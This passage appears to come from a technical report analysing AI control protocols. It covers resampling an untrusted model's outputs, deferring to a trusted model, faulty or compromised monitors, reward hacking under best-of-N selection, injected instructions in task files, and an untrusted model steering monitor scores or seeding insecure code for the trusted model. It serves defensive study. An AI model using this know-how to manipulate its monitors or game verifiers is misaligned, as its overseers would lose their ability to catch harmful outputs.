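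Nobody had tried to mislead these models, so the six failures are blind spots rather than compromises. They show that an honest scorer's highest scores can be unreliable on the kind of output the invoice company wants to check. The other 59 combinations are evidence in favour of resampling when the scorer is honest and n is no larger than 32. The results are also reassuring about blind spots, though not about compromise, because a company could have found most of the bad cases by ordinary means. How often a model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one was almost as good a predictor of where fewer draws would help as a measure confined to the top scores.

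### Turning points and hedging

Gui and colleagues prove that under best-of-N selection, the harm rate V(N) has at most as many peaks and troughs as Q(u). If the monitor meets the likelihood-ratio condition, Q has no peaks or troughs, and every extra draw lowers the harm rate or leaves it unchanged. In the mixed case, Q has one turning point, so the harm rate has at most one. It falls and then rises if c is below one half, and it never falls if c is one half or more.

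*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) says that true quality can always improve, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or always decline. It states that best-of-N selection gives at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. That claim is too strong. Suppose the least suspicious 0.1% of outputs are harmful, the next 9.9% harmless, the next 70% harmful and the most suspicious 20% harmless. The harm rate then rises from 70% with one draw to 77% with two, falls to 5% with fifty and rises again to 63% with a thousand, which makes two turning points. A company that has seen one turn therefore shouldn't assume it has found the best n, unless it also knows the shape of Q.

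Khalaf and colleagues explain the decline by the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the same way, the best-scoring of many outputs is often one whose score makes it look better than it is. They propose hedging by relying less on the score. One way is to choose a smaller n. Another, called Soft Best-of-n, picks at random among the n outputs but gives better-scoring ones higher odds. A setting called the inverse temperature controls how much higher those odds are. At zero, every output is equally likely, which returns the harm rate to p. At very high values, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.

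The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best setting from a sample of outputs whose scores and true quality are both known. In one simulation, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5% of scores. Hedging raised the expected true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

Hedging works well against a fault that stays the same after calibration, but much less well against a compromised monitor, because c may change. Suppose a company tests its monitor at p = 0.5 and c = 0.2 and correctly chooses three draws, for a harm rate of 33.5%. If the untrusted model's outputs later get the lowest score twice as often, c becomes 0.4 and the harm rate with three draws rises to 51.5%, which is worse than using no protocol. A company that expects c to change should choose n for the highest c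 it considers plausible. If that value is above one half, the best choice is a single draw.

### Draws for the same task are not independent

The formulas so far treat every draw as independent, but some tasks are much more likely than others to produce harmful outputs. Ordinary errors also vary between tasks. Iyengar considers a small language model that solves maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of problems. The measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

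An injected instruction has a similar effect on harm. If someone has hidden an instruction in a file that the untrusted model must read, every draw for that task starts from the same file. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives some early evidence. CAISI used injected instructions to try to make an agent built on a 2024 model carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on each task. Repetition helped the attacker, but the chance of success must have differed a great deal between tasks.

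Suppose that half of all tasks produce harmful outputs 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average p is still 50%. With a perfect score and five draws, the harm rate is about 30%, compared with 3% for independent draws. With c = 0.2 and three draws, it is 44%, compared with 33.5%. Resampling loses most of its benefit because the tasks with the 90% rate often produce no harmless output to select.

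Drawing again only after a flag has the same weakness. If the monitor flags only harmful outputs, a task whose first draw is flagged has a 90% chance of being bad. The next draw is then harmful with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. This is above the 50% average because the flag is evidence about the task as well as the output.

In the extreme case, an injected instruction makes every draw harmful. A system that must release one of them will then do harm whatever the scores are. A system that draws once and blocks suspicious outputs releases a harmful one only if the monitor misscores it, which happens 20% of the time if c is 0.2. If the company instead draws five outputs and withholds them only when all five look suspicious, the chance that it releases a harmful output is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With ten draws it is 89%. A system that keeps drawing until an output passes will release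 a harmful output on every such task, after five draws on average. Tests of such protocols have found that resampling can give this kind of attacker more chances to get a harmful output released.

These last figures assume that the monitor's mistakes vary from draw to draw. If the mistakes depend only on the task, the monitor misscores either all the draws or none, and the chance of release stays at 20% for any n. Extra draws then help neither the attacker nor the company, because there is no harmless output to find. On such a task, the replacement has to come from somewhere other than the untrusted model.

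## Experiments on choosing among many outputs with a faulty scorer

The theory of best-of-N selection predicts that drawing more outputs can make the result worse if the scorer is faulty. Experiments with robots, computer programs and maths answers show how often this happens when the scorer makes ordinary errors. In each experiment, the researchers also had a more accurate check than the scorer, so they could count how often selection picked a bad output that had scored well.

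### A robot with an inaccurate simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm. The robot's policy, an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, proposes up to 75 short action sequences at each decision. A verifier simulates each sequence, scores it separately for safety and task progress, and combines the two scores with equal weight. The robot carries out the best-scoring sequence for five steps and then decides again. The 60 test cases involve grasping objects, avoiding obstacles and working near human hands, and the robot tried each case ten times per setting.

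The researchers put errors only in the verifier and left the policy and the world in which the robot acted unchanged. In one version, they added random noise of about 10 cm to the object positions the verifier predicted. In the other two, its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

More candidates helped a little on average across all 60 cases and the three kinds of error. The robot completed the task without a safety violation in 43.8% of attempts with one candidate and 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for a verifier without errors. The share of attempts with a violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, whereas the error-free verifier cut it to 4.5%. The faulty verifiers gave about half of the error-free verifier's gain in safe completions, but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations.

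Some groups of cases got worse as the number of candidates grew:

| Cases and verifier error | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations | Attempts per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working near people, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Avoiding obstacles, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
| Handing over a soda can, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
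| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |

These declines are weaker evidence than the pooled result, because the researchers picked the groups after seeing the results, to illustrate the effect. The samples are also small, and the fall from 82% to 70% is a drop from 41 successes to 35. With 18 attempts per case instead of ten, safe completion in that group still fell, from 77% to 64%, but stayed above 80% with the error-free verifier. The decline in the obstacle group was less clear with the extra attempts. In both groups, the verifier's predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so overoptimistic scores may not fully explain the declines. A task with a frying pan is a clearer example of overoptimistic scoring. The predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.12 to 0.20 between 5 and 75 candidates, while their true score stayed near zero.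 The robot almost never succeeded, although it reached 100% success with the error-free verifier.

Individual decisions show more directly how selection goes wrong. A verifier can predict a violation and still rank the action first because it scores well on progress, which is a problem with the weights, or it can fail to predict a violation at all. To isolate the second problem, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from 40 of the cases with noisy positions and applied a stricter rule, which discards every candidate with a predicted violation and then picks the one with the most progress. The rule chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions when given the first five candidates, and at 161 when given all 75. All these unsafe actions had perfect safety scores, so applying the same score more strictly would not have removed them.

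Part of this increase may come from situations where nearly all the policy's proposals looked dangerous. With five candidates, the rule found none acceptable at 268 decisions, which the count of 95 excludes. With 50 or more candidates, it always found an acceptable one. A robot that stopped when its first few candidates all failed might avoid some of these unsafe actions, though the researchers did not test whether stopping would be safe. The invoice company has the same choice between stopping and drawing more candidates on a task where the untrusted model nearly always writes harmful code.

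### Programs that pass limited tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, published two years earlier, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found a similar problem with code. They drew many short Python programs from each of several language models and used a benchmark's original tests as the verifier. They then ran the passing programs on a much larger set of tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off their decimals passed the original tests, because those tests contained only whole numbers.

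A wrong program that passes the tests is a false positive. False positives limit the accuracy of any method that retries until an output passes. For several weaker models, this limit was below the accuracy of GPT-4o, a stronger model, on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling against those tests would have let them match it.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if computation is free but false positives do damage. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a false positive a penalty between 0 and 8, and no program a value of 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to try. The best limit also depended on the model. For some models, false positives rose only slowly with more attempts, and at low penalties their best limit was much higher. For code that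 protects customers' invoices, a penalty of 4 is probably too low.

The true ceilings may be lower than the measured ones, because the larger test sets can also miss errors. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), an AI verifier searched for inputs that would reveal errors and exposed a wrong solution to a programming contest problem that had passed all of a benchmark's tests.

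Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but Iyengar later found that each one is more likely to pass the original tests. The share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Reward models with a fixed threshold showed the same pattern. Under 16 of 19 of them, wrong maths answers from a large Llama model passed more often than those from a small one. The difference disappeared once the threshold for each Llama model was set to let through 90% of its correct answers. A company that upgrades its untrusted model should therefore measure its monitor's miss rate again, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

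The false positives in Stroebl and colleagues' data were also harder to read than correct programs. Gui and colleagues found the opposite with reward models, where the wrong programs that scored highest looked polished. A likely reason is that style can sway a model that reads the code but has no effect on test results. The monitor in a resampling protocol also reads the code, so polished errors are more relevant there.

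### Passes that come after many failures

Stroebl and colleagues also found that false positives become more common on later attempts, even though the model generates each program independently. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves most easy tasks within a few attempts, so programs that pass on later attempts come mainly from hard tasks, where wrong programs far outnumber right ones.

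They illustrate this with a simple model of two kinds of task, using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model gets 87% of easy tasks right and 13% of hard ones, and 58% of tasks are easy. Every correct program passes the tests, and so does a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, 16% of the programs that pass are wrong. If the first attempt fails the tests, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and 42% of the programs that pass on the second attempt are wrong. On the third attempt, 58% of those that pass are wrong. If accepting a wrong program does as much damage as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

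Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in the selection of training examples for maths models. Developers often draw several answers to a problem and train on one that passes an automatic check. For a given problem, let α be the share of the model's answers that are right, and ε the share of wrong answers that pass. If every right answer passes,

share of passes that are false = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

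With ε at 5%, about 5% of passes are false when half of the answers are right, 31% when one in ten is right, and 83% when one in a hundred is right. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. It matters because a single pass in N attempts suggests a pass rate of about 1/N, and so a low α. Putting that estimate into the formula gives

ε(N − 1) / (1 − ε),

which is 5% for two attempts, 16% for four and 37% for eight. It reaches 100% at N = 1/ε, or 20 attempts here, because by then the check's own error rate is enough to explain a single pass. This is a crude estimate, but Rao and colleagues also prove a more careful version. If α starts out equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the expected share of false passes rises with each further attempt needed to get one.

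They tested the prediction on a model that answered each maths problem up to eight times. The automatic check compared only the final answer with a reference answer, so an answer with unsound reasoning could pass. Three people with doctorates in mathematics examined 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group each came from. Two AI models judged 1,000 passing answers from each group.

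| Who judged the passing answers | Pass within 2 attempts | Pass after 3–4 | Pass after 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% false | 35% false | 49% false |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 35% could be. The AI judges ranked the groups in the same order as the mathematicians but found far fewer false passes, in one case about a quarter as many. A company that used a similar model to audit its monitor could badly underestimate the monitor's misses.

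In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0", which gave the check a fixed fault. At least one draw matched the false answer 4.3% of the time with two draws per problem and 28.1% of the time with sixteen. If each draw had an independent chance of about 2.2% of matching, sixteen draws would produce a match about 30% of the time, so the larger number of draws can explain nearly all of the increase.

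A company can use these results without improving its monitor. It should record the number of attempts behind each output and set a low limit on attempts, because an output that passes on the eighth attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on the first, even if their suspicion scores are identical.

### Softer selection, new weights and caution

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies on the robot, both with 75 candidates. The first was soft selection, the hedging method of Khalaf and colleagues, which makes better-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen but doesn't always choose the top one. When the verifier's simulated arm was too weak, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When the arm was too responsive, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2% and violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. The gains were smaller with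 noisy positions, where safe completion rose from 44.5% to 45.8% and violations fell from 9.8% to 8.2%.

These gains are promising but uncertain. The best degree of softness differed for each kind of error, and the figures are for the best of four settings. With 600 attempts per setting, a gain of about four points is only around one and a half standard errors. The two larger gains also took the robot past the 49.8% it achieved with an error-free verifier and ordinary selection, which correcting for the verifier's errors can't easily explain. Perhaps soft selection also helps because even an accurate score covers only the next five steps.

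The second remedy kept soft selection but changed the weights on safety and progress. The researchers rescored saved candidates in an accurate simulator and chose the weights that would have selected the best ones. In the group near people, safe completion had dropped to 70%. Soft selection gave 68% with the old weights and 86% with the new ones. The results across all cases were much less encouraging. On the 57 cases not used to fit the weights, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm was too responsive. When the arm was too weak, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, both safe completion and violations increased, even though the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same cases. The fit had given the noisy safety score a weight of zero, so the combined score no longer penalised predicted violations.

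In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) propose penalizing unusual answers, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it has learned from. They train a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large error by this network on a new answer suggests that the answer is unusual. The system subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward and selects the answer with the highest result.

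The table gives accuracy at the best number of draws and then at 512 draws. The second network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

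Caution reduced the decline on all three benchmarks. On the two harder ones, the system did better when it did not use the reward model and picked the most typical answer. Some of caution's benefit may come from formatting. In an example Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, which probably made it easier to recognise as unusual.

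### When an opponent chooses the errors

None of these scorers was tested against an adversary. Best-of-N selection favours wrongly approved outputs whatever the reason for the approval, so the same effect occurs with a compromised monitor. These experiments do not show how large the effect would be, because its size depends on which outputs are scored wrongly.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with random errors, in which a small language model answered school maths problems correctly 20.9% of the time. Choosing among 32 answers with a perfect check raised this to 77.2%. Accuracy was 53.1% with 10% of the check's verdicts flipped at random, 28.7% with 30% flipped, and 21.1% with half flipped. Random errors therefore removed the benefit of selection but didn't push accuracy below that of a single draw. If one wrong answer in ten instead received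 the very best score, and all the problems were equally hard, a wrong answer would win about 93% of the time among 32 draws. Accuracy would drop to about 7%, a third of what the model achieves with one draw, even though the check wrongly favours one wrong answer in ten both here and in the experiment with 10% of verdicts flipped. A company therefore can't use experiments with accidental errors to decide how many draws are safe.

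In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to a misled monitor. They added one false sentence to the description of a programming task, for example that a list is already sorted. One model wrote 64 programs from this description, and a verifier wrote tests from the same description to choose among them. The false sentence lowered the share of chosen programs that were correct by 4 to 14 percentage points in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark. The verifier also wrote fewer tests that could have exposed the false assumption. Selection still beat taking the first program every time, so the scores had not become useless or inverted.

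In one of these combinations, He and colleagues also compared ways to recover. More tests from the same verifier added about one point, and more candidates subtracted 0.4. A separate check that did not rely on the false sentence added 4.7 points, or 5.4 with more computation, though 5.4 points is only about eight programs. The false sentence was fixed in advance, but an untrusted model that can influence its monitor might adapt when the checks change, so even the separate check could do worse against it.

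Soft selection and new weights have a similar weakness, because the untrusted model's influence on the scores may grow after the company has calibrated them. Caution needs no outputs of known quality, and it may catch an attempt to influence the monitor if the attempt requires strange text. But Yu and colleagues train the second network on answers from the same model whose outputs the system later judges, so the network learns to treat that model's usual output as normal. A harmful function that looks like the model's usual code would receive little or no penalty.

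## What deferral to the trusted model loses and keeps

Deferral takes the replacement from the trusted model instead of resampling the untrusted one. The monitor's score then only determines whether the untrusted model's output is used, so deferral avoids the effect that makes best-of-N selection dangerous.

### The harm rate under deferral

Suppose the company sets a deferral budget d, and the trusted model redoes the share d of all tasks whose outputs have the highest suspicion scores. Let t be the share of harmful outputs that the system defers, and q the share of deferred tasks on which the trusted model's own output is harmful. The general relation for protocols that touch only flagged outputs then becomes a sum of the harm that escapes deferral and the harm that the trusted model does itself:

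harm rate = p(1 − t) + dq.

Research on learning to defer began with a sum of the same form. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) defined a system's loss as the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus an outside decision-maker's loss on the cases it passes on. If every case passed on adds the same fixed loss, the sum describes a system that declines to answer those cases, which is how blocking works.

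Suppose p is 5%, d is 10%, and the trusted model never does harm. Out of 1,000 tasks, the untrusted model writes 50 harmful outputs and the system defers 100 tasks. A sound monitor with t = 0.9 catches 45 of the 50 harmful outputs, so the other 5 go out and the harm rate is 0.5%. An uninformative score catches 5 of the 50 by chance, as deferring a random tenth of tasks would, so the harm rate is 4.5%. An inverted score catches none, so the harm rate stays at 5%.

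| Monitor | t | Harm rate if q = 0 | Harm rate if q = 0.2 | Deferral helps if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 45% |
| Half of harmful outputs misscored | 0.45 | 2.75% | 4.75% | 22.5% |
| Uninformative | 0.1 | 4.5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Inverted | 0 | 5% | 7% | never |

In the second row, c is 0.5 and the monitor still catches 90% of the harmful outputs it scores correctly. The last column, pt/d, is the share of deferred outputs that were originally harmful.

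With a harmless substitute, the harm rate is p(1 − t), which can't exceed p. At worst, a manipulated score fills the budget with 100 outputs that were already harmless. Deferral is then useless, but the harm rate stays at p. Resampling can raise the harm rate above p. At the same p, with five draws for every task, an inverted score raises it to 22.6%. If the monitor misscores half of the harmful outputs, the harm rate is 11.9% with resampling and 2.75% with deferral.

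If the trusted model's substitutes are harmless, deferring on the 100 outputs results in the same harm rate as blocking them, but the company gets the trusted model's work on those tasks instead of nothing.

If the substitute is not harmless, the harm rate can rise to p + dq. This gives the 7% in the table, where the score is inverted and the trusted model is also misled on a fifth of the tasks it receives. Even if the trusted model did harm every time, it could add at most d, because it handles only that share of the tasks. The company sets d, so it can limit this damage without knowing how good the scores are.

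### When the substitute is also misled

The bound at p depends on q being zero, and q refers only to the deferred tasks. The trusted model's average record can be a poor guide to q. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and defers such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, deferring makes the diagnosis worse, however good the doctor is at everything else.

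Suppose the trusted model writes harmful code on 2% of all tasks, but only within a difficult tenth of them, where its rate is 20%. Deferring on 100 random tasks would add about 2 harmful functions. If the scores happened to send the trusted model 100 tasks from the difficult tenth, or if the untrusted model could arrange this, deferral would add about 20. A company that had measured only the 2% average would expect about 2.

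Deferral can fail when a task's input misleads both models. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tasks include a file with a hidden instruction, and the untrusted model writes harmful code only on those 50. A sound monitor defers 45 of them to the trusted model, which has to read the same file to do the task. If the trusted model follows the instruction every time, all 45 replacements are harmful. With the 5 that the monitor missed, the harm rate is 5%, the same as without deferral, even though the monitor worked. If the trusted model follows the instruction half the time, the harm rate is 2.75%.

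In this case the harm rate still can't exceed p, because the trusted model does harm only where the untrusted model would have done it too. Deferral is worse than having no protocol only if the trusted model fails on tasks that the untrusted model would have done safely. A weaker model may well do that, because it makes mistakes that a stronger one avoids and may also be fooled by input that a stronger one would recognize as deceptive.

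Ordinary code can mislead a model without any hidden instruction. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) describes a task in which the model had to write the code that reads a GIF image's dimensions for libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library. The instructions did not mention that a dimension might be zero, which leads to a division by zero, but the library's other image readers check for this and reject such files. When the surrounding code lacked the check, GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed all the tests but was open to attack in every run. When the surrounding code included the check from another reader, GPT-5.4 copied it, and its code was secure in every run. For this one task, q would be 1 or 0 depending on which files the model saw.

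Other evidence suggests that models often don't copy bad examples. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, tested whether six models would reproduce a vulnerability after seeing one insecure piece of code. They did so only 1.0 to 5.5% more often, a difference that chance could explain. This is compatible with the GIF result, because a single bad example may have little effect on a model that has already learned the safe pattern, whereas in the GIF task only the surrounding code showed that a check was necessary. The GIF task was also chosen as an illustration, so it shows that q can be very high on a particular task but is weak evidence of how common such tasks are.

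The invoice company could easily have a task like this. Its repository might contain an older download function that never checks whose account an invoice belongs to. A trusted model that copies this function will leave out the same check. If the untrusted model wrote the older function, it has influenced the trusted model's code, even though the trusted model never reads the output it is replacing. Telling the trusted model to ignore faulty code may not be enough, since *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites earlier work in which such instructions helped only partly.

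The company could also use that paper's method to estimate the effect. The researchers prepare versions of a repository that differ only in whether the related code is secure, have a coding agent do the same task in each, and compare how often the result is both correct and free of known vulnerabilities. If the company ran this comparison on its trusted model, it would learn how much q depends on the existing code. Its estimate of q would be a minimum, because the vulnerability checks can miss holes.

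### Good work replaced by weaker work

Even a sound monitor raises false alarms, and under deferral each one replaces good work with weaker work. In the example with 100 deferred tasks, 55 of the original outputs were harmless when the monitor was sound, 95 when its score was uninformative and all 100 when its score was inverted.

The loss depends on how far apart the two models are in capability. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) ran two models from the same family, with 30 billion and 355 billion parameters, on 500 real software problems. They grouped the problems by how long an experienced engineer would need to solve them.

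| Difficulty | Number of problems | Small model solved | Large model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 261 | 36% | 68% |
| Over an hour | 45 | 2% | 36% |

Over the whole set, the small model solves about 43% of tasks and the large one 69%. If the invoice company's two models were this far apart and its false alarms fell evenly across tasks, it would lose about 14 solved tasks in 1,000 with a sound monitor and prevent 45 harmful releases, while with an inverted score it would lose about 26 and prevent none. The loss would be proportionally greater if the false alarms fell mainly on hard tasks, where the small model almost never succeeds. This seems likely because the code for a hard task is usually longer and less familiar to a weak monitor.

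False alarms also take up places in the budget that should go to harmful outputs. If 100 harmless outputs score higher than every harmful one, they fill the whole budget and t is zero, even if the monitor ranks the other 900 outputs perfectly. Scoring about a tenth of the harmless outputs too high can therefore make deferral useless. If the company used a fixed threshold instead of a fixed budget, the system would defer the 45 harmful outputs as well as the 100 harmless ones, and the trusted model would do 145 tasks instead of 100. When false alarms increase, the threshold therefore protects safety but lets the quality of the work fall, which the budget would prevent.

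AI companies already accept this trade in their products, though mainly to stop users from misusing a model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions, many of them legitimate, to a less capable model, Opus 5. A more precise filter later reduced these switches by about 85%. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that legitimate security work may go to GPT-5.2 when automated detectors mistake it for something dangerous.

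In Anthropic's system, the substitute is safer because it is less able to help with dangerous biology. Limited ability doesn't give the same protection when a trusted model writes ordinary software, since even a weak programmer can leave out an account check. The trusted model's q is low only if it has harmless aims and works carefully.

One false alarm can also affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the filters check files and search results as well as the user's words, so material from somebody else can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If a coding system worked the same way, one suspicious passage in a supplier's file could send a whole session's work to the trusted model.

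### What deferral achieves in ordinary use

Most deferral between AI models goes in the opposite direction. In a model cascade, a small, cheap model tries every case first and passes those it is unsure of to a larger model. A cascade is meant to save money, but it too depends on a score that picks out the right cases to pass on.

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested cascades at Khan Academy on 2,100 decisions about whether a student's explanation met a marking criterion. The small model gave a verdict and a confidence score. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Claude Opus 4.6 as the large one, the cascade passed only 7% of decisions to the large model. Its chance-corrected agreement with human markers was 0.802, compared with 0.819 for the large model alone, and it cost 76% less.

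The Gemini cascade did less well because the small model's confidence was nearly the same for every decision. Burleigh measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.857 for Haiku and 0.678 for the small Gemini model, and guessing would give 0.5. The Gemini cascade did not match its large model at any threshold, although the small Gemini model was not much less accurate than Haiku.

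Burleigh's results also show that a substitute model can perform much worse on the cases it receives than it does overall. Opus's agreement with the human markers was 0.819 over all decisions but only 0.471 on those that Haiku passed on, though this was still higher than Haiku's 0.211. A cascade sends the hard cases to the better model, whereas deferral to a trusted model sends them to the worse one.

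The inverted score has a counterpart in cascades too. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) consider a small model that passes on only the cases it would have got right. The system then runs the large model but is no more accurate than the small one alone. Their analysis assumes that the large model gets right every case the small one does, the same kind of premise as q = 0. This assumption is not quite true in practice. Zhou and colleagues found a few problems that their small model solved and the large one did not, though some of these may be due to chance because they ran each model only once.

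### Certified deferral

A company may want a guarantee as well as good average performance. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) studied how to provide one for a model that either answers a question itself or defers to a human. Shen tested eleven small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on school science and the other, TruthfulQA, made up of questions that invite common misconceptions.

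The models were poor at detecting their own errors. AUROC was close to 0.5 for the smallest models and no higher than about 0.66 for any model. One 12-billion-parameter model answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but its confidence was hardly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Shen's certificate starts with 200 questions whose answers are known. If the model would answer n of these itself at a given confidence threshold and get k wrong, a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper limit on the true error rate with 95% confidence. Choosing the best of several thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so the procedure requires stronger evidence for each one. If no threshold meets the risk budget, the model gets no certificate and defers every question.

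With a budget of 20%, which allows at most a fifth of the model's own answers to be wrong, three of the 22 combinations of model and question set were certified. The certificates allowed Qwen2.5-14B to answer 99.8% of the science questions and 43.6% of TruthfulQA, and Qwen2.5-7B to answer 93.3% of the science questions. Actual error rates in these three cases were between 8% and 14%. No combination was certified with a budget of 10%, in large part because the sample was small. If a model gets 16 of the 200 questions wrong (8%) and the threshold is chosen from about twenty, the upper limit on its error rate is about 15%.

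Certifying that harm is rare takes far more data. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, the invoice company would have to check about 600 functions and find no harmful ones to certify that at most 0.5% of released functions are harmful.

Shen also proves that recalibration can't make up for a poor ranking. Recalibration replaces each confidence score with a more realistic one, for example by lowering every score of an overconfident model. If the change preserves the order of the scores, then every threshold on the new scale selects the same cases as some threshold on the old scale, so the available combinations of coverage and error stay the same. The proof also applies to suspicion scores. The 100 most suspicious outputs remain the same, so t does not change. Recalibration can help the company choose a sensible threshold, but it cannot move a harmful output whose suspicion score is too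 low into the budget.

Shen calls the certificate void unless later cases come from the same source as the 200 test questions. In Shen's tests, five models kept the threshold chosen for the science questions when they answered TruthfulQA, and all five exceeded the 20% budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that another kind of guarantee missed its target in 14 of 16 runs after a move to a new dataset. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not reduce the number of misses.

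Nobody chose those questions to defeat the certificate. Against an opponent, the certificate has the same weakness as a calibrated number of draws, because the untrusted model's influence over the scores may grow after the test. If that influence grows, t falls, and a larger test would only have given the company a more precise estimate of the old value.

Some methods do not assume that the data stay the same. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) compared several in 16 settings, with medical and maths questions presented in deliberately unfavourable orders. Three methods that fix their threshold in advance exceeded the permitted error rate in 4, 4 and 7 of the settings. In the worst case, 31.8% of the released answers were wrong. The paper's own method never exceeded the limit, but it released no answers in 9 settings. Under deferral, the trusted model would then do every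 task, and the company would get nothing from the stronger model.

Their method also needs an automatic check of whether each answer was right, and they assume this check is reliable. Such a check is easy for a maths problem. But a company may not discover a hidden branch in an invoice function for months, and if it had a reliable check for such branches, it would not need the monitor.

### When an opponent controls who gets the task

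Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, include the opponent in the theory. In their setting, a router assigns each case to a main model or to one of several experts, and an attacker can alter the input within fixed limits to change the router's choice. With one expert, let c₀ be the cost of the main model's answer and c₁ the cost of the expert's. Their worst-case deferral loss is then

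c₁ × [an alteration can keep the case from the main model] + c₀ × [an alteration can keep it from the expert],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If the router always chooses the main model whatever the attacker does, the loss is c₀, as it should be. If the attacker can push the case either way, the loss is c₀ + c₁. Only one of them will answer, so this overstates the damage and errs on the side of caution. With more experts, the formula has a term for each and a correction for costs counted more than once.

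Finding the router with the lowest worst-case loss is computationally intractable, so Montreuil and colleagues train the router on a smoother approximation. They prove that, under some conditions on the kinds of model allowed, the worst-case loss is within ε₀ plus a constant times ε₁ of the best achievable. Here ε₀ is the main model's gap from its best possible performance, and ε₁ is the gap between the router's training loss and its minimum. The best achievable loss may still be high if the attacker is loosely constrained or the experts are weak.

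Tests of the method used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and three experts, one of them deliberately weak. The table gives the share of images that the whole system classified correctly.

| Method | No attack | Attack on the routing in general | Attack that steers cases to the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Robust | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

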